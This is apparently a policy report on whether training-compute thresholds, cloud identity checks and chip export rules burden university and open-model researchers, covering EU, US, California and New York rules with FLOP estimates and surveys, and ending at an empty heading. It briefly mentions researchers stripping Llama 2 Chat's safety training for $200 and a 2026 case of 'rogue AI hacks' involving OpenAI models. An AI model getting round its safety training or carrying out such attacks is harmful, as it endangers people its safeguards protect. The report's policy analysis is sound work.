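# Do compute thresholds, cloud identity checks and chip export licences burden academic and open AI research?

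## Why regulate computing power, and how much do researchers use?

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", it runs on. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Since 2022, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules covering those chips or the amount of arithmetic they perform. University labs and small developers use the same kinds of chip in far smaller numbers, and critics say rules meant for the largest companies also burden these smaller users.

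Three kinds of rule are at issue. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer has legal duties. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires cloud providers, the companies that rent out processing power, to establish who their customers are. A chip export rule requires exporters to get a government licence before shipping advanced AI chips to certain countries. Only a threshold can put a duty directly on a research group. The other two affect researchers indirectly, for example when a cloud provider asks them to fill in a form or a chip order arrives late or not at all.

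### The case for oversight through compute

The standard case for regulating computing power, or compute, comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The report argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few companies supply it.

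Supercomputers are detectable because they are so large. The report's example is an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. A machine that size needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. The report also notes that a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, so a regulator still depends on the owner to report that.

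Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it from the network. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Regulators can also measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed. Talent has no comparable measure; citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers.

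One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used for most AI training). Export regulators therefore have only a handful of firms to deal with.

By the report's estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules that cover only very large quantities of those chips would leave nearly all computing unaffected. The first guardrail Sastry and colleagues proposed was to exclude small-scale compute. They pointed to the cloud identity checks ordered in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order since revoked, which covered customers renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations.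 They wrote that such a run would cost at least $100 million, a level that "[n]o individual consumer, or even university lab or start-up" would reach. That figure is, if anything, too low, because their footnote calculates it for a run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10^25 operations. The same assumptions give roughly $520 million for 10^26.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a similar argument about legal thresholds. Training compute tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold falls on developers who can afford to comply. They want thresholds used only as a first filter, followed by a closer evaluation of the model to determine what safeguards it needs. But they note that chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so a fixed threshold gradually covers less wealthy developers. The promise to leave small users alone holds only if somebody keeps revising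 the threshold, and Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least every year.

The same report accepts several of the critics' objections. Requiring cloud companies to report on their customers could expose private or commercially valuable work, and information that a regulator collects can leak. Much of the digital economy grew because people could compute without asking permission, and the authors accept that new checks could slow it. They also worry that a government could use its control over access to compute to suppress dissent, and that large companies could capture the regulator and turn the rules against competitors.

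Other concessions concern whether regulating compute works at all. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Researchers also spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model that anyone could download. Rules aimed at giant training runs miss both cases. To catch them through compute, a regulator would have to cover the amounts that academics use, and could then no longer defend the rules by saying they spare small users.

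According to the paper, governments license chip exports by country and organisation because they cannot reliably monitor what a foreign buyer does with a chip. This can block harmless scientific work and give researchers from some countries the impression that they are the target.

Later work has particularly questioned whether compute is quantifiable. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) observes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Ansari also expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated over time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from inference, the computation a model performs when people use it, which training thresholds ignore. Regulating inference would mean dealing with huge numbers of small requests from ordinary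 users. I think this is the more serious problem for the promise of narrow scope, because inference does not divide neatly into a few large runs and everything else.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

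For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The six is roughly the number of operations training needs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards from the error to correct the parameters takes about four more.

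For Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar figure, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, by counting the operations in a single training step and scaling up to the full run.

Hardware gives another way to reach the total. Take eight H100 chips, the contents of one high-end server, running for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds:

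8 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The 40% is an assumption, and a well-tuned server can exceed it. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short benchmark runs that eight H100s could train Pythia-6.9B in 32 days, which implies close to 60% of the same peak. The difference matters little for the law, because the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is 10^25 FLOP, and the server in the example would need about a century to reach it.

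| Computation | FLOP | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One A100 for a week at full speed | 1.9 × 10^20 | Heim and Koessler |
| Training Pythia-1B | 1.9 × 10^21 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Eight H100s for 30 days at 40% | 8.2 × 10^21 | Calculation above |
| Training Pythia-6.9B | 1.3 × 10^22 | Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Training AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Training GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | Sastry and colleagues |

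### What academics have

Eight H100s were more than most academics had access to in 2024. That April, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in universities, recruiting them by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The common range was one to eight GPUs for days or, among the better resourced, weeks. Only 10% had any access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, partly because owning hardware is cheaper. A server with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years.

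Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at three out of five or lower. Several complained of long waits for a GPU, which one respondent said sometimes lasted up to two or three days, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. Only 17% trained models from scratch on large datasets (pre-training), and those models had under a billion parameters. These numbers describe a small, self-selected sample of fifty people in early 2024, and the hardware has changed since then.

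The team's benchmarks were more encouraging than its survey. Training Pythia-1B originally took three days on 64 GPUs. With better software settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same scale. It examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a few projects used far more than the rest. However, only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and when the researchers compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 46% of the authors reported more GPUs than their paper did.

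Most of the papers in the study used this limited computing power to examine how existing models behave or to adapt them to new tasks, and only 13% concerned pre-training. They most often used Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. A rule that discourages developers from releasing such models can therefore harm universities that will never train a large model themselves.

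Public computing fills part of the gap. The main US effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives researchers access to computing and data. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. A separate programme announced in August will put $100 million into regional AI infrastructure, starting with ten hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

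Individual grants of computing time can be sizeable. TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026) reports that Nvidia's contribution to the NAIRR pilot gave researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. If those were eight-chip H100 machines, four of them running for a month at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That would be enough to train Pythia-6.9B twice, but is only about 1/300 of the EU line.

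Access to computing power remains uneven. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive US universities supplied about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and took roughly three quarters of the computing time. Germany has a similar divide. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) records a local computing cluster at 55 of 64 universities but at only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences. Many of those clusters consist mainly of ordinary processors, so these counts overstate what is available for AI.

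At the other extreme, a Swiss respondent to the 2024 survey mentioned a national initiative that would soon supply H100s to all the country's universities. Khandelwal and colleagues checked the number and found it was 10,000. Running together for a month at 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP. No single lab is likely to get the whole machine for a month, so the assurance that universities operate nowhere near regulated levels holds for labs, though not always for national research computers.

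### Scarcity with and without a rule

Compute regulation does not cause most of the shortage in these surveys. An H100 cost about $30,000 in September 2024, not including the server. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. A US lab that wants more chips needs money or a better place in the queue. It needs no export licence to buy them at home, and repealing every rule on compute would not get it more GPUs.

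The burden of a rule is what it adds to the difficulties researchers already face. It could add hours of paperwork, or lead to a refused cloud account, a failed chip order, or a developer's decision not to release a model. Even a small addition can hurt researchers who have no spare time or resources. Allen and Taufer describe researchers at poorer institutions doing administrative work themselves because nobody else is there to do it, and the same researchers would probably have to fill in any new compliance forms.

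The burden of a rule differs for university labs, open-model developers and researchers outside the United States. University labs mostly run small experiments on other people's models, so rules are more likely to affect them as cloud customers or users of open models than as developers with legal duties. Open-model developers range from non-profit groups to companies as large as Meta. Some train models large enough for a compute threshold to matter, and they cannot control what others do with a model once they publish it. Researchers outside the United States may belong to either of these groups, but they also depend on American chips and often on American cloud companies, so export licences and checks on foreign customers can affect them too.

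For researchers abroad, it is hardest to tell whether regulation or ordinary scarcity limits access to chips. A respondent from Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging", but gave no reason. Price, thin local supply or export licence requirements could each explain the difficulty.

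## Do training-compute thresholds reach academic and open models?

The training-compute thresholds now in force place almost no burden on an ordinary university lab. The lowest, in the EU, is 10^23 FLOP, which the eight-H100 server from the previous section would need about a year to reach. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Large public projects and developers of big open-weight models are closer to these thresholds and would be affected first if legislators lowered them.

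### The thresholds and their exemptions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first US threshold, at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to notify the government and report how they protected the models' weights (their trained parameters). Heim and Koessler write that companies also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

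The order also had a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which could have affected academic science. AlphaFold 2 fell below it, but Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute built with university partners and Nvidia, exceeded it more than twentyfold. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. The institute released it a month after the revocation. Because the order addressed "companies", it is unclear whether a non-profit or a university would have had to report such a model.

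The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no compute figure for the lower tier, but under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indicator, and a model above the threshold that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, can fall outside the tier. Since August 2025, providers in this tier have had to write technical documentation, inform the developers who build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

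The Act has two exemptions that matter to researchers. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a lab that trains a model purely to study it has no duties. That exemption is harder to claim for a lab that publishes a model for anyone to use, but Article 53(2) waives the documentation duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The copyright policy and data summary remain compulsory. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

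Most academics adapt other people's models, and the Commission's guidelines treat them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A lab with eight H100s would have to fine-tune it for more than two years to exceed a third of that, and even then the lab's duties would cover only the modification. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, dealt mainly with other parts of the law, and the Commission's original proposal for it did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

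California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one must publish a basic transparency report and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits and excluding models below the compute threshold. The law also sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

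New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same figure. Governor Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue.

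The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish seven items before release, including a means of contact, the model's languages and its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. The amendment has no open-source exemption, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

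The bill counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) together towards the 10^26 threshold. On the natural reading, a lab that uses a few GPU-weeks to fine-tune somebody else's giant model is still not a frontier developer, because the bill defines one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.

New York exempts the state's Empire AI research consortium, as well as accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. California has no broad exemption of this kind, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The difference has no practical effect on universities at the current threshold of 10^26 operations, which is far beyond any university's budget. It would start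 to matter at a lower threshold, as would the limits of New York's exemption, which leaves out universities outside the state and independent non-profit labs.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Status | Exemption for research or open models | Time for eight H100s to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | EO 14110, biological-sequence models | Revoked January 2025 | None explicit | 1 year |
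| 10^23 | EU indicator for general-purpose models | In use since August 2025 | Pure research; reduced duties for open-source models | 1 year |
| 10^25 | EU systemic-risk presumption | In force since August 2025 | Pure research only | 100 years |
| 10^26 | EO 14110, general models | Revoked January 2025 | None explicit | 1,000 years |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No broad university exemption | 1,000 years |
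| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | New York universities and Empire AI | 1,000 years |

### The dispute over SB 1047

Much of the belief that thresholds threaten open research goes back to an earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The final version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

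Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would cripple academic research, force a "kill switch" on open models and punish developers for what others did with their work. The first claim is wrong if it means the bill would have regulated universities directly, because no university was spending $100 million on a training run. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result as a new model only after spending more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

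The final text does not support the kill-switch claim either. The shutdown duty applied only to models and copies "controlled by a developer", so it did not cover weights that other people had already downloaded.

Li's third claim was much stronger. The duty of reasonable care did cover modified copies below the $10 million threshold. Llama 2 Chat's safety training had been removed for $200, so a company could hardly promise that nobody would do the same to its next open model. If Meta had stopped releasing large models as a result, universities would have lost tools they rely on. SB 53 left out the shutdown and reasonable-care duties, so this objection is much weaker against the current law.

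By contrast, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

### Apertus, a public model between the lines

The clearest test of the European rules comes from Switzerland. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open language model. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

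6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Swiss team's training run used 63 times the compute set by the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, and a little under two thirds of the systemic-risk threshold. The team used up to 4,096 GPUs on Alps, the national supercomputer. Eight H100s would need more than sixty years to do the same work.

Apertus generates text and anyone in the EU can download it, so the general-purpose duties apply even though its makers are Swiss and mostly academic. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits free use and modification, so the open-source exemption leaves two duties, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

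The developers did much more than that. They applied websites' current opt-outs from AI crawling to data collected in earlier years, filtered out personal information, and used a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat its sources word for word. They also published the training code, intermediate versions of the model, a training-data summary in the EU's format, and a document on the EU's code of practice. Reproducible research needs much of this anyway. The main extra cost was probably legal and data-filtering work, which a national programme can pay for more easily than a single professor.

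The universities' next version of the model could fall under the Act's heaviest duties. Doubling either the parameters or the training data would raise its training compute to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developers would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks and would lose the open-source exemption. They could argue that the model did not pose systemic risk, but they would have to make the case themselves.

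Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This puts it above the Act's threshold, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Openness makes some of the resulting duties harder to meet, because Meta can test the model before release but cannot monitor or recall the copies that people run on their own machines. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before August 2025. In California and New York, the model falls below the threshold and triggers no duties.

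### Hooker's objection and the "first filter" reply

Among these models, more training compute does not always mean greater capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, activates 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about half the compute used to train Apertus, yet DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger on most reasoning and coding tests.

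In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and extra computation when the model is used all raise capability, and a count of pre-training operations misses much of this gain. It is also impossible to predict reliably which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker concluded that the thresholds then in place were shortsighted and likely to fail, and recommended adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

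Hooker gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with over twenty times as many parameters. But the law counts operations, and Llama was trained on over four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. That gap is still large enough for a threshold to cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one, but it is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

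Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant problems but misdescribed both the rules that use thresholds and the purpose of a threshold, which is only to act as a first filter. Such a filter has to work before training ends. Nobody can evaluate a model that does not exist yet or count its users before release, but a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. Heim and Koessler also expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which leaves regulators time to adjust.

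This is a good answer for a harmless model above the threshold, whose developer loses some time and money on an evaluation. It does less for a dangerous model below the threshold, which never triggers an evaluation. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. New York's statute grants no comparable power.

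Heim and Koessler also wanted thresholds to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. That reason is weaker now that labs put far more computation into reinforcement learning. The EU and New York both count later training, which is better for identifying powerful models but makes the total harder to work out for anyone building on an earlier model.

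### Would lower thresholds catch researchers?

The case for lower thresholds got stronger in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), stated that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, counting post-training. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more.

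So the 10^26 threshold, which was chosen to identify frontier models, now misses many of them. Under New York's text, transparency and incident reports concern "frontier models", and a Claude model trained with less compute than 10^26 does not legally count as one, however capable it is. The EU's 10^25 threshold may still catch many of these models, though using "considerably less" compute could put some below that too.

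Politicians and companies had already begun to consider wider rules. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted, leaked in October 2026, would have set the frontier threshold at 10^25. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

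California may go further than SB 53, which did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November the state published recommendations that include baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing throughout development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, that would remove the protection a compute threshold gives small companies. Universities are not companies, but a non-profit that releases open models could reasonably be unsure whether the standards would apply to it.

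Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would still not cover any academic model described here, though Apertus would fall only just below it. A threshold of 10^24 would cover Apertus, Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and one of 10^23 would cover work that a well-funded lab could do on one server in a year. At the prices behind the earlier estimate of $520 million for a 10^26 run, runs of 10^25, 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP cost about $52 million, $5 million and $500,000 respectively.

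Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined the related idea of tightening limits on access to compute until they stop misuse of small models. Puri measured the compute used by five ordinary academic and business workloads, including protein structure prediction, and found that each needed more than any of the harmful uses in the study. A limit based on compute alone therefore could not block those harmful uses without also disrupting the legitimate work. Puri chose the workloads as common and varied examples, and only some are academic, so they do not show how many labs a particular limit would affect.

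The lowest threshold seriously proposed comes from researchers who want to stop frontier development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have governments monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training Apertus would be illegal. A run on eight H100s would enter the monitored range after about 37 days, and training Pythia-6.9B from scratch would also fall within it. The researchers accept these consequences because they think the alternative is catastrophe. Anthropic's figures support their argument that a high limit would not hold, but a treaty this strict would affect academic research.

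Under laws stricter than today's but short of a ban, the burden on researchers would depend as much on the duties imposed as on the compute threshold. Apertus shows that a university consortium can publish a data summary and a copyright policy for a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Requiring systemic-risk assessments and incident monitoring at that level would demand much more. If the threshold fell, a revenue test like those in California and New York would protect a small non-profit from the heaviest duties, but it might not protect a university. Large research universities take in well over $500 million a year, and New York's definition of a large developer refers simply to "annual gross revenues". Legislators who lower the threshold would need to write a research exemption that also covers universities outside their own state.

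## What would cloud identity checks ask of researchers?

The United States has not put its proposed cloud identity rule into force, so it currently requires nothing of researchers. Under the 2024 draft, a researcher outside the country would have to prove their identity before renting even one GPU from an American cloud company. Researchers inside the country, whatever their nationality, would mostly have to show only that they were in the United States.

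### Two rules in one document

The draft is the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. It carries out two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. The order told the department to require cloud companies to find out who their foreign customers are, and the Department of Commerce (2021) asked for comments on how to do this. Two years later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on foreigners who train large AI models on American clouds, and for identity checks by foreign companies that resell those clouds.

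Only the AI half depends on scale. The cutoff of 10^26 operations that Sastry and colleagues cited as a protection for small users was in Biden's order. The identity half covers any "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software, including free and trial services. It has no minimum amount of computing power. A minimum would have defeated the purpose, because a hacker needs only a cheap server.

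A foreign customer is anyone who is not a "U.S. person", which includes citizens, permanent residents, American institutions and anyone physically in the United States. An Indian doctoral student working in Ohio is therefore a U.S. person, but becomes a foreign customer when they go home to Delhi for the summer.

Before opening a foreign customer's account, the provider would have to collect:

- a name, a street address and the place the customer will work from
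- payment details, such as the card or account number
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP address (network address) the customer connects from, with the date and time of each login.

The department decided not to require national identity numbers because it thought that would be too burdensome. An institution would also have to name its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who own at least a quarter of it or exercise "substantial control". A public university has no owners, but its rector might well count as exercising such control.

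The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or some other method, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Each provider would largely set its own procedures for failed checks, including when to refuse an account, allow restricted use in the meantime or close the account, and how to help legitimate customers who fail. The draft sets no deadline for a decision. Violations carry a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a provider has little financial reason to work through an unclear passport scan with a customer who spends $50 a month.

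Providers could apply for an exemption by setting up a programme to detect and deter abuse. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could withdraw the exemption at any time. The Secretary could also exempt a type of account or customer, which might spare universities, but the draft's application procedure is only for providers.

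A separate power could be much harsher for researchers abroad. If the Secretary found that a significant number of people in a country were using American cloud services for hacking, they could bar or restrict accounts for everyone located there, for up to a year at a time. The factors the Secretary would first have to weigh include harm to legitimate business but do not explicitly include research.

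The AI half of the draft would require a provider to report within 15 days when it knows, or has reason to know, that a foreign customer's transaction "could result" in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the developer's security practices. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so the draft contains no compute figure. The draft defines training as any process by which a model learns from data. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, pointed out that this might include fine-tuning. A lab in Nairobi that adapts a 70-billion-parameter open model therefore could not rule out being reported.

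### One GPU or thousands

Three months before the draft appeared, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a much narrower scheme. It called for in-depth checks only on customers buying about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which at the time meant a handful of developers. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could add up a customer's use without looking at its code or data. They could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and start the checks before the customer reached it. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it.

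A student in Nairobi who rents one H100 uses far less compute than a company in Paris that trains a frontier model on thousands of them. At 40% utilisation, the student would need about 1,600 years to match GPT-4's training run.

| Customer | Commerce draft | Egan and Heim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student in Nairobi, one GPU | Identity check before the account opens | No in-depth check, perhaps a light one |
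| Company in Paris, frontier model | The same check, its owners' details and a report on the training run | In-depth check |
| Company in San Francisco, frontier model | Proof that it and its owners are U.S. persons | In-depth check |

The last row shows that the identity checks work poorly as AI policy, because they cover the student but not the American company. Biden's order did, however, give American developers separate reporting duties.

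Egan and Heim would require more information from the customers they did check. Their possible requirements include proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, the purpose of the project, and home addresses and government identity numbers for key staff. They also list senior managers with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern" as a sign of a high-risk customer, which could cause problems for a university spin-off whose founder still holds a research post in Beijing.

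They also suggested combining their scheme with Trump's 2021 order, with light checks for every cloud customer and full ones only above the threshold, so the student might still have to fill in a form. A compute threshold wouldn't catch a hacker using a cheap server, so their scheme could replace the AI half of the Commerce draft but not the identity half.

### Would a university cluster count as a provider?

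Universities also supply computing, and the draft does not make clear whether that would make them providers. It defines a provider as any U.S. person that offers an IaaS product, including a free one. An American university is a U.S. person, and a cluster on which people run their own code fits the description of an IaaS product. The draft has no express exemption for universities, and the department rejected a general exemption for small organisations because hackers could exploit it.

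However, the draft defines an account as a "formal business relationship" and a customer as someone who "contracts" with the provider. A professor who gives a co-author in Brazil a login has probably done neither. The department's cost estimates cover cloud companies and telecommunications resellers, which suggests that it was not thinking of campuses. But a cluster operator that signs agreements with outside institutions and records their usage comes close to the definition.

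Staff and students working in the United States are U.S. persons, so a university would have to verify only its users abroad. But if it counted as a provider, it would also need a written identification programme and an annual certification to the department, which the department expected to take 8 to 24 hours. The easiest way to avoid these requirements would be to stop giving logins to people abroad, and foreign collaborators would then lose access.

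Universities outside the United States could have a similar problem when they buy cloud services. A national research network that buys American cloud capacity and passes it on to universities looks like a "foreign reseller", and under the draft it would have to run its own identity checks.

### What the checks would cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them a combined $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It assumed there were none for the low estimate and included all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in the high one, though it conceded that most of them would probably not be affected.

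The department expected each verification to take an employee 20 minutes, or about $39 of staff time. The low estimate includes $77,880 a year for verifications, enough for 2,000 at that rate, and the high estimate includes $71.5 million, enough for 1.8 million. Two thousand new foreign accounts a year is implausibly few for an industry that sells worldwide.

Industry estimates were far higher. SIIA calculated that American banks had spent about 5.2% of their revenue on customer checks in 2019, applied the same share to cloud revenue and arrived at $2.5 billion a year. The comparison is weak because banks also have to monitor their customers and report suspicious activity. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registrars, counted over 17,000 firms in the census category closest to the draft's definition. One of its members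 estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks. Resellers could avoid some of that work and expense, since the draft allows them to adopt their supplier's programme.

These figures cover only the costs to providers. They include the 20 minutes an employee spends on a check, but not the week a student might wait for the result or the loss of a project if the provider refuses. Delays and refusals would matter little to most academics, because they rarely rent cloud computing, but would matter more to people who rely on free trials and donated credits because their university has no cluster.

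### Objections and replies

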